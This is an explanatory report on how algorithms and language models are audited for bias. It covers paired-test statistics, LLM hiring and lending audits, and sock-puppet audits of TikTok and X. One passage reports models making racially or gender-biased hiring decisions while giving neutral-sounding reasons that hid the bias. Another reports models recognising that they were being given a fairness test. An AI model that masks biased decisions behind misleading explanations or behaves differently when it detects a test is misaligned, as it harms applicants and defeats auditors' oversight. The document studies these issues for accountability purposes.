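# Auditing methods for machine behaviour and their use outside research

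## What an audit of machine behaviour is, and who it is for

An audit of machine behaviour is a planned test of how a computer system behaves, done by someone other than the team that built it. The system may be a search engine, an online shop's pricing software, a face classifier or a chatbot. An audit might test whether Google shows adverts about arrest records more often when people search for names common among Black Americans than for names common among white Americans.

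*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes how Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name in 2012 to find a paper and saw an advert headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record, and she paid the advertiser's fee to confirm that its files held none. A search for a colleague's name brought up an advert from the same company that didn't mention arrest. Sweeney then collected the adverts that Google served for more than 2,000 real people's names, some likely to belong to Black people and others to white people. Adverts suggesting an arrest record were up to 25% more likely to appear for the Black names. The cause remained unclear. Advertisers may have aimed the wording at Black names, or they may have given Google several versions of the advert and let the software show more often whichever drew the most clicks.

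### The basic terms

In software engineering, "audit" has an older sense. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites a definition from the IEEE, a professional body that sets technical standards, under which an audit is an independent check that software and the process of making it conform to rules, plans and specifications. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents, whereas behavioural auditors test the running system. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, allow either approach, but they ask for a concrete target, an expectation to judge it by, and the aim of holding someone to account. The auditor may work for the same company as the engineers, as long as the audit is separate from the engineering. Birhane and colleagues call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation under examination, and external if they do not.

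An audit also differs from the tests companies run every day. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different users and studies how the users respond, whereas an audit studies the system. Metaxa and colleagues add that an audit's conclusion comes from many results taken together, while an ordinary software test passes or fails case by case.

Machine behaviour is what a system does in response to its inputs and surroundings, studied by observation and experiment. A 2019 Nature article by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, *Machine behaviour*, popularised the term. Iyad Rahwan told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he liked the word "behavior" because it emphasises what people can observe. The word doesn't imply that a machine is to blame for what it does. *Machine behaviour* points out that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to study how dogs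 behave.

The usual reason for auditing a machine-learning system's behaviour instead of reading its source code, given in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), is that the code reveals little about what the system will do, since discrimination often arises from the interaction between an algorithm and its data. Most outsiders also cannot get the code. They have only black-box access, which means that they can send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the least access an auditor should have, and notes that it works well for software because an auditor can send a program the same query many times, which is hard to do with a human recruiter.

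In a controlled audit, the auditor sets the inputs and varies one factor while holding the others fixed. The smallest version is a paired test, in which the auditor gives the same system two inputs that differ in only one respect. A single pair proves little, because many systems give different outputs to identical inputs. A claimed effect has to be larger than this variation, which is called the noise level.

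### From housing tests to algorithms

The method began with experiments on people. American laws of the civil rights era banned racial discrimination in housing and employment, but some landlords and employers did not comply. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors sent actors of different races, with similar incomes and backgrounds, to ask about the same kinds of homes. On average, landlords rejected Black applicants more often and quoted them higher rents. Other researchers sent letters, which give tighter control because two CVs can be identical except for the name, whereas two actors always differ in more than race. In the 2004 experiment that inspired Sweeney's study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding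 names.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in a conference paper also called *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen and chose display criteria that favoured American's flights. The company's president defended this before Congress. In 1984 the regulator required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

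Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure alone would work for modern platforms. They set out five designs for an audit:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the software and examine it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and reading it may settle little. Reddit published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers survey users about what a platform has shown them, or ask for the records themselves, a practice now known as data donation. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but people misremember, and nobody controls how one user differs from the next.
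- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and saves the answers. A journalist at The Atlantic used this approach to count 76,897 film micro-genres at Netflix.
- In a sock puppet audit, software runs automated accounts that imitate users, so that the auditor can assign each account its characteristics and record what the platform shows it.
- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, paid or volunteer humans take the place of the automated accounts.

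Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly for legal reasons. In 2014, they believed that American computer-misuse law might prohibit a program from posing as a user but would probably allow a person to do the same for pay. Researchers have since added auditing agents, which are language models that plan and run tests on another model.

The move to platforms changed the purpose of audits. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually targets one named company, so Sandvig and colleagues compared it to investigative reporting or a prosecution and expected the company to resist. They also valued the way use in court had made the older studies "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them". An algorithm audit's design and result could be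 this simple, but running it would often take purpose-built software and more trials than a few research assistants could manage by hand.

Rahwan and colleagues widened the subject five years later. They observed that the people studying machines were mostly those who had built them, and that engineers are seldom trained to run experiments on behaviour. They took the study of animals as their model. A researcher can follow one machine across different conditions, as Sweeney did with Google, or compare several machines in the same condition. Their sample questions include whether a pricing algorithm charges some customers more and how a driverless car divides risk between passengers and pedestrians.

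*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 early audits of public systems, selected from over 500 screened papers. The yearly number of audits rose from one in 2012 to 22 in 2019. The largest group, 29 audits, looked for distortion, where a system presents media in a way that obscures the underlying reality. Another 21 looked for discrimination, seven for wrong predictions or classifications, and five for improper use of personal information or other people's content. Twenty-five of the audits examined search engines, probably in part because anyone can query them.

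Several audits found a small left-leaning tilt in Google's results, but one of these also found that the ranking moved the average slightly to the right. Another saw virtually no difference between searches for Democrats and Republicans. Bandy left out nine studies of how people experience algorithms because they concerned human behaviour, and noted that there was little work on Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok. Researchers have since audited TikTok, for example in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which examined advertising to minors there.

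### Running an audit, reading it and acting on it

Sandvig and colleagues ended by calling for government, researchers, concerned users and public interest advocates to audit platforms routinely. Such calls tend to conflate three roles. One person runs the audit by choosing the question, sending the inputs and analysing the outputs. Another reads the audit and has to judge whether the finding is sound. A third may be the only one who can act on the finding, by changing the system, withdrawing it, fining its owner or refusing to buy it.

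A regulator with technical staff can fill all three roles, while an academic usually fills the first and hopes that others will fill the rest. Metaxa and colleagues, who are unusually open about their audience, write mainly for researchers who want to conduct audits and secondarily for academics, journalists and others who want to interpret them.

Publishing information does not ensure that anyone can use it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen of the public lists in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Oversight authorities and watchdog groups, who were well placed to read the entries, found them of limited use, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) argues that accountability requires a body that can ask for information, discuss it with those responsible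 and impose a sanction. By that standard, even a sound audit with attentive readers does not provide accountability if no one can impose a sanction.

### The decisions that audits serve

The intended user of a method is the person its authors expect to run it. Often this is a non-specialist, someone without training in audit research. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists possible auditors who have no contract with the developer: independent researchers, journalists, law firms, regulators, civil society groups, users and affected communities. These groups face different decisions, so they need different things from an audit.

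A journalist has to decide whether to publish a claim that a company may well deny. One screenshot is weak evidence for such a claim, so the reporter needs to know whether many users see the same behaviour. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites Stanford University's AI Audit Challenge for the view that audits let reporters and officials check what companies say about their algorithms.

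Regulators decide whether to open an investigation and, later, whether to order a change or impose a penalty. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a research body, reviewed technical methods for regulators. In its examples, a regulator might want to know whether a platform disproportionately amplifies COVID-19 misinformation, whether its measures against illegal content work as it claims, or whether it recommends harmful material to children. The answer has to withstand a legal challenge.

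Campaigners choose which system to oppose and what to pursue, whether a lawsuit, a moratorium or abolition. They can often do this with other people's research. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, relies on interviews, legal analysis and earlier studies. Birhane and colleagues credit its work with reversing the algorithm that graded British A-level exams and halting a Home Office algorithm for sorting visa applications.

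Workers decide whether to contest a ranking, a rate of pay or a dismissal, alone or with others, but they seldom see enough to judge. One audit in Bandy's review found that TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, tended to place workers perceived as Black lower in its search results than those perceived as white, which no single worker could have seen from their own account.

Ordinary users want to know whether to trust a service, change its settings or complain. Some have investigated together. Customers of the travel company Priceline pooled their hotel bids and the outcomes on a site called BiddingForTravel, and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) describes a tool that lets individual users explore how personal attributes affect the content a platform recommends.

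An organisation buying software needs to decide whether to sign the contract and on what terms. For that decision, the scope of an audit matters as much as its verdict. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an independent firm that found no bias. But Geiger and colleagues note that the company kept its most controversial features, such as facial analysis, outside the audit, so a buyer could learn nothing about them from the verdict alone.

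### What counts as uptake

Uptake is the use of a method by people other than its authors, outside any study the authors arranged. A teacher who tries a tool in its authors' workshop counts only if they later use it outside the workshop, for example to check a marking program. People who write about uptake may be measuring any of four things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

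The easiest thing to establish about a tool is that it is available, meaning a stranger could obtain and run it. Inventories measure this, such as the review of 435 audit-related tools that Kun cites.

After users complained that Twitter's software cropped Black faces out of image previews, the company released the code and held a contest for outsiders to find biases, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). People who tested the software found similar problems with pictures of elderly and disabled people. The contest entries are good evidence that outsiders tried auditing, but they don't show whether anyone audited a second system.

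Continued use is harder to document because someone has to keep watching after the launch. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes a long-running case in which journalists, campaign groups and prosecutors check official claims about illegal logging against open government data. Their checks have informed enforcement since 2004. These auditors examine a government's record, so the case is only a parallel for audits of software.

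The last measure is whether the results change anything. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that their effects were often unclear, even when media coverage counted as an effect. A company that changes its system after an audit doesn't have to say why, and some effects appear only years later.

People can also use an audit's findings without using its method. In the Gender Shades audit of 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a balanced set of photographs to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. One of them, Face++, had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements, and two years later Gebru and a larger team found no significant differences in the systems tested earlier. Geiger and colleagues report that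 the findings also reached a documentary, Buolamwini's testimony before Congress, and critics of police surveillance, who used them to argue against facial recognition altogether. Neither the critics nor the legislators had to run the test themselves.

Published audits are useful to people whose question a researcher has already studied. But a warehouse worker who suspects that this month's scheduling software gives part-timers the worst shifts will probably find no published audit of it, and so needs a method that a non-specialist can run.

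## Paired tests: changing one input and comparing the outputs

The simplest audit the warehouse worker could run is a paired test. With access to the scheduling software, they could enter the same employee twice, once as full-time and once as part-time, and see whether the shifts differ. They would then have to repeat the comparison many times and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

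### From job adverts to language models

Paired tests descend from job-application experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's in 2004. That experiment found an advantage for white-sounding names that was modest in absolute terms, about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points for the same experiment, after adjusting for employer and occupation.

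Testing a language model instead of an employer removes one weakness of these experiments. A recruiter would notice the same CV under two names, so researchers had to send each employer CVs that differed in other ways too. A model that receives the two versions in separate requests has no record of the first when it judges the second.

### The steps

1. Choose one factor to vary. It need not be a name. Amazon once had an internal recruiting tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts. An auditor could have looked for this by adding a line about a women's sports team to one CV in each pair.
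2. Build the matched inputs, and check that neither group gets the stronger applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe making this mistake in a side test. Rewording the instructions seemed to turn the models against Black names, but those names had landed on weaker applications. The effect all but vanished when they compared like with like.
3. Randomise the order. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that models comparing two strong candidates favoured the first, and that they favoured the later one when the candidates were weak. These effects were mostly larger than the gender effects.
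4. Send some identical inputs more than once to measure the noise level. Many auditors set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero and assume that its answers will then repeat exactly. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that they may not.
5. Fix the outcome and the statistical test before collecting any data. A model can give a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a salary, and an auditor who tries all four and reports the most striking has given chance four opportunities.
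6. Compare the outputs within each pair, and count how many pairs differ in each direction.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong when there are more than two groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models on profiles with names from six groups. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two runs on the same input, and they interpreted the result, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. Morla and colleagues proved that with six groups and normally distributed noise, the ratio is about 2.25 even if names have no effect. The remedy is to compare the spread of the six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce in six scores.

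### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an auditor takes 1,000 CVs and makes two versions of each, identical except for the name. A model then decides, for each version separately, whether to invite the candidate to interview.

| | Version B invited | Version B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version A invited | 500 | 60 |
| Version A rejected | 40 | 400 |

The model invited 560 of the A versions and 540 of the B versions, a gap of 2 percentage points. Both versions got the same decision in 900 pairs, so the evidence about which name the model favours comes from the other 100. In those, the model invited only the A version 60 times and only the B version 40 times.

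The auditor calculates the standard error of the gap to see how precise the estimate is. With *b* pairs favouring A, *c* favouring B and *n* pairs in all, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, or about 1 percentage point here. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 3.96 points, so the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4 points.

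McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the split. If the name made no difference, each of the 100 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which is 400/100, or 4.0. This gives a p-value of about 0.046, meaning that chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4.6% of the time. That is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. On the invented data it gives 3.61 and a p-value of about 0.057, which is above the threshold. An auditor who chose the formula after seeing the results could therefore report the difference as either significant or not significant.

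Suppose changing the name changes the decision for 10% of CVs. If the model also gives different decisions on 10% of CVs when it receives exactly the same text twice, the 10% is noise, and only the uneven split in the changed decisions could be an effect of the name.

Suppose this was one of twenty comparisons, covering several names, jobs and models. If names had no effect anywhere and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0025. The result then fails by a wide margin. With 100 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 66 to 34 to pass. Many auditors use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they declare significant.

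*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this kind of test to a court case. The assumption of no effect is like a legal presumption, the party that disputes it carries the burden of proof, and the threshold determines how often the auditor will wrongly accuse a system. A stricter threshold requires more data. If the true gap were 2 percentage points and the two outputs differed in a tenth of pairs, an auditor would need about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 threshold, and about 3,700 at 0.0025.

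### What recent audits of language models found

Gao and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test. They wrote fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States and asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap was 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as in the invented example, but the 95% interval ran only from 1.82 to 2.43.

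None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

In lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gaps in the opposite direction. The researchers took real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, changing the neighbourhood to a mostly white one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models judged 8,373 pairs, and three of the models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic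 neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, rejected both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons, which an audit that counted only rejections would have missed. When it rejected both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it cited the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions.

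The audit's prompt stated the share of minority residents outright, and the paired versions also differed slightly in neighbourhood income, so the audit did not vary race alone. The audit also left out credit scores, which real lenders use. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable effect from changing only an applicant's name. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models scored applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

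A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They recovered almost all of an added gap of half a ranking position, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of a tenth of a position from zero. They could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions in hiring, but not in lending or triage. The study is therefore good evidence against large name effects in these five models, but weak evidence against small ones.

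### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to invite women, but a model could do this and still estimate lower salaries for them.

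The format of the question may also matter. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, and asked for the better candidate. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that nearly all the models preferred the female names. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports the same preference in head-to-head choices, but results closer to equal when models judged each CV alone. Vohra and Ravikiran found no difference between scoring and ranking, but they let models declare a tie. Without that option, a model choosing between two equal candidates has to rely on something irrelevant, such as the name or the order.

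Another difficulty is that "a name rarely points to one clean attribute", as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) puts it. Names that suggest race also suggest social class, and Morla and colleagues found that models picked up both. A gap between the outputs for two names therefore reflects everything the names suggest.

Adding more signals of a trait makes the trait clearer, but makes it harder to identify which signal caused a difference in the output. Keita and colleagues' male and female CVs differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four of the models, they tested the stereotyped wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The wording affected salaries in every model. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in three of the four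 models when the prompt gave the model the role of an ordinary recruiter, but only in Llama when the role was a senior HR expert.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the way a request signals the user's identity affects a model's answers. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The requests signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. For each signal, they measured how the answers differed from those given to a request with no signal.

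The shifts for Black and white users were nearly identical when the same kind of signal was used, with a correlation of about 0.98. For users of the same race, the correlation between different kinds of signal was only about 0.66. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some signals and white users with others. Replacing one list of names with another made almost no difference, so repeating a test with new names does little to check its result, while repeating it with a different kind of signal checks it more rigorously.

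This may help explain the most striking conflict between the audits. Llama-3.1-8B showed the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test but the largest penalty for minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. The audits used different decisions and signals, so neither result establishes how the model treats race in general.

### Realistic inputs, prompts and versions

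Simple test prompts can miss a bias that appears in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they justified the biased decisions in neutral terms, so reading their explanations would not have exposed the bias.

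Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models always ranked all four equal. Asked later what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did exactly the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. When the applications varied in quality, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time and stopped giving ties. An auditor who wants to compare candidates side by side should therefore mix the matched applications with others of varying quality.

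Small changes to the prompt can move a result in either direction. In the mortgage test, Llama-3.1-8B's average gap fell from 12.0 points to 5.6 when Agarwal and colleagues told the model to ignore the neighbourhood, but rose to 14.1 when they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood slightly widened the gap in Qwen2.5-7B. Agarwal and colleagues used one chat format for all the models instead of each model's own, which may have changed how the models responded to these instructions.

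A finding about one version of a model may also not hold for the next. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.61 points in favour of Black names for GPT-4o-mini, and undetectable for GPT-5.4-mini. An employer using the newest of these models would learn little from an audit of the oldest. Auditors need to report the exact model, date and prompt with each finding, and someone has to repeat the test when any of them changes.

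### From a model's verdict to a person's decision

Most of these audits measure what a model recommends, but in many companies a person makes the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. They asked 528 Americans, recruited online, to pick three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two from one other ethnic group, and the fifth was unqualified. Across 1,526 usable trials, participants saw either no recommendations or simulated AI recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias.

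Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, people favoured white candidates about 90% of the time, and the reverse happened when it recommended only non-white ones. Milder bias in the recommendations also affected people's choices. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them.

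This suggests that human review is a weak safeguard against an obvious bias, but it doesn't establish how a small one would affect reviewers' decisions. Even the milder recommendations favoured one group by far more than the gaps of up to 3 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. The participants also worked quickly on an invented task, with no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the person hired.

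A workplace comparison could get closer to real decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes one at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The comparison covers AI recommendations alone, recruiters searching by hand, and recruiters who combine the two. Recruiters choose whether to look at the recommendations, so the jobs in each group may differ in other ways.

### What a non-specialist can do with a spreadsheet

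A careful person with no statistical training could do much of this work. They could write the CVs, swap the names with find-and-replace, shuffle the order with a random-number column and record each answer. They could also send a sample of the CVs twice, unchanged, and count how often the two answers differ. The gap and McNemar's statistic each take one line of a spreadsheet, the built-in chi-squared function gives the p-value, and the Bonferroni correction is a single division.

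The practical obstacle is the number of queries. The invented example needs 2,000 requests before any repeats, which is too many to paste into a chat window by hand, so someone has to write a short program or find a tool to send them. A person working by hand might manage 100 pairs, which could reveal a gap as large as the one found in the New York mortgage applications but would usually miss a 2-point gap.

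Other parts of a paired test need a statistician, preferably before the data are collected. These include deciding how many pairs to collect and handling pairs that are not independent. Gao and colleagues, for example, used each job advert for four pairs, and had to allow for the likelihood that decisions about the same job would be similar. Rankings and comparisons among several groups need methods beyond McNemar's test. So does a claim that a system is fair, because failing to find a gap in a small sample is not evidence that there is none.

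The hardest decisions in a paired test are about the inputs, and they require more than statistical training. Someone who knows how a company hires can judge better than most researchers which details a realistic prompt should include and what a name or neighbourhood would suggest to a recruiter there. Paired tests also work best when earlier requests don't affect the output. A social media feed depends on what an account has done before, so an auditor has to build up the account's history as well as choose its inputs.

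## Automated accounts: experiments on personalised feeds

In a paired test, the auditor can send the same request twice and treat the answers as separate trials, but this doesn't work for a personalised feed. TikTok's "For You" page, the stream of videos that appears when a user opens the app, depends on what the account has watched, skipped and liked. An auditor who notes the first ten videos and then tries again is testing a different input, because those ten videos are now part of the account's history. Because each account has only one history, the auditor also can't find out what the same account would have seen if its owner had been older.

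Auditors use automated accounts to study personalised feeds. They decide in advance how each account will behave, then compare the feeds of accounts that differ in one respect. Journalists have used the method too. For example, the Wall Street Journal used it to study TikTok in 2021.

### How the audit works

Suppose a newsroom wants to know whether a video platform shows more gambling content to men than to women. It would first register several accounts, each with its own email address and a fresh browser profile, so that nothing carries over from earlier browsing. To make an account appear to be in another country, it would send the account's traffic through a proxy, which relays it from a connection in that country.

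A new account has no history, so the software builds one, for example by searching for football and watching the results to the end. The male and female accounts follow the same rule and differ only in their registration details. They browse at the same hours for several days, because popular videos change from day to day. The software records every video that appears, including those it skips, and a person or a model labels each one as gambling or not.

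The newsroom also needs control pairs, accounts with the same gender and the same rule, to measure noise, which can be very high on a feed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two identical accounts at the same time and found that the hashtags on their videos were on average only about 10% similar, where 100% means identical hashtags.

Chance differences between accounts can also grow. If one account happens to receive a poker clip in its first hour and watches it, it may then receive more poker clips. Videos from the same account are therefore not independent observations, so the newsroom needs many accounts in each group, not just many videos.

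Some of the signals that personalise a feed come from outside the platform. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026), a preliminary study, used 100 automated accounts that watched one sports video on YouTube, visited news articles on other sites and then returned to YouTube. In Chrome, YouTube's recommendations became very slightly more similar to known false claims. The study found no such increase in Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. An auditor who reuses a browser could therefore let its earlier browsing history affect the results without noticing.

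### Separating the signal from the behaviour

Suppose an auditor sets up one account with a stated age of 25 that clicks on music and another with a stated age of 55 that clicks on politics. If the older account's feed then shows more politics, the platform may have responded to the age, the clicks or both.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the quantity that isolates the response to age. A signal, *s*, is anything about the user that the platform can observe or infer, such as a birth date. The behaviour policy, *π*, is the rule that turns each post into an action. The outcome, *Y*, summarises what the account saw, for example the share of posts that were political. The effect of changing the signal from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is then:

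Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*]

E stands for the average over many runs, and the policy is the same in both terms. Morosini and colleagues argue that older designs estimate something else, because the policy changes along with the signal:

E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*₁] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*₀]

Adding and subtracting E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*₁] splits this into two parts:

(E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*₁] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*₁]) + (E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*₁] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*₀])

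The first bracket is the platform's response to the signal, and the second is its response to the behaviour. A platform that ignored age would still show the 55-year-old more politics because of the second bracket. Studies of volunteers mix the two responses because people of different ages use platforms differently. Studies with scripted accounts also mix them when the script for an "older user" changes what the account clicks on.

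The combined figure is still useful to a parent who wants to know what teenagers see on a platform, because that depends partly on how teenagers behave. But to find out whether a company treats people differently because of their age, a regulator needs to know how the platform responds to the age signal alone.

If the platform shows the older account different posts, the accounts' clicks will differ even under a fixed policy, and those clicks will affect later posts. Δ includes these knock-on effects.

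### The audit of X

Morosini and colleagues tried to measure Δ on X, formerly Twitter, from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, basing details such as age, race and education on census data, and political outlook on a Pew Research Center typology. Each persona became a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The model had no memory of earlier posts, so the policy stayed the same throughout.

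The researchers planned to run 80 accounts for each persona, all with the same prompt. Twenty would keep the persona's own details. Each of the other three groups of 20 would change one signal: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the internet connection. X doesn't require users to declare their gender or location, so the researchers had to assume that it inferred them.

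The study planned for 1,120 accounts, the number in the paper's abstract, but verification failures at registration left 826. The accounts were active for 13 days on average and recorded about 243,000 posts. They spent half their sessions on the For You feed, which an algorithm ranks, and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order.

The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the For You feed. The changes are relative, so the 39.2% increase in toxic posts means a rise from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%.

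| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You feed | Change for left-leaning personas | Change for right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
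| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The comparison measures the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone, because the For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Morosini and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's behaviour could have changed the size of the effects. The model opened the replies to 57% of posts, which is probably far more than most people do. If left-leaning personas opened the replies to hostile posts, X may have treated this as interest and shown them more such posts.

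Those habits matter less for the demographic comparisons, because accounts with the same persona share them. In these comparisons, the researchers measured how much each signal changed the gap between the two feeds. Averaged over all personas, two of the 18 effects were statistically significant before correction for multiple testing, and neither was significant after it. An older age raised the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points.

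These averages were imprecise. For political posts, the 95% interval for the effect of a male name ran from −1.45 to 3.25 points, while the gap between the feeds was only about 5 points. The audit is therefore good evidence against large average effects but not moderate ones.

Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. For all six types of post, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that every persona's effect was zero. Seven estimates for left-leaning posts were significant, but the effects went in different directions and largely cancelled out in the average.

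These results suggest that X's feed responds to demographic signals in ways that depend on the rest of the profile. They don't establish which users are worse off. About half of the 26 significant estimates could be false positives, and each persona had only about 15 accounts per condition. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

### An audit built around a legal rule

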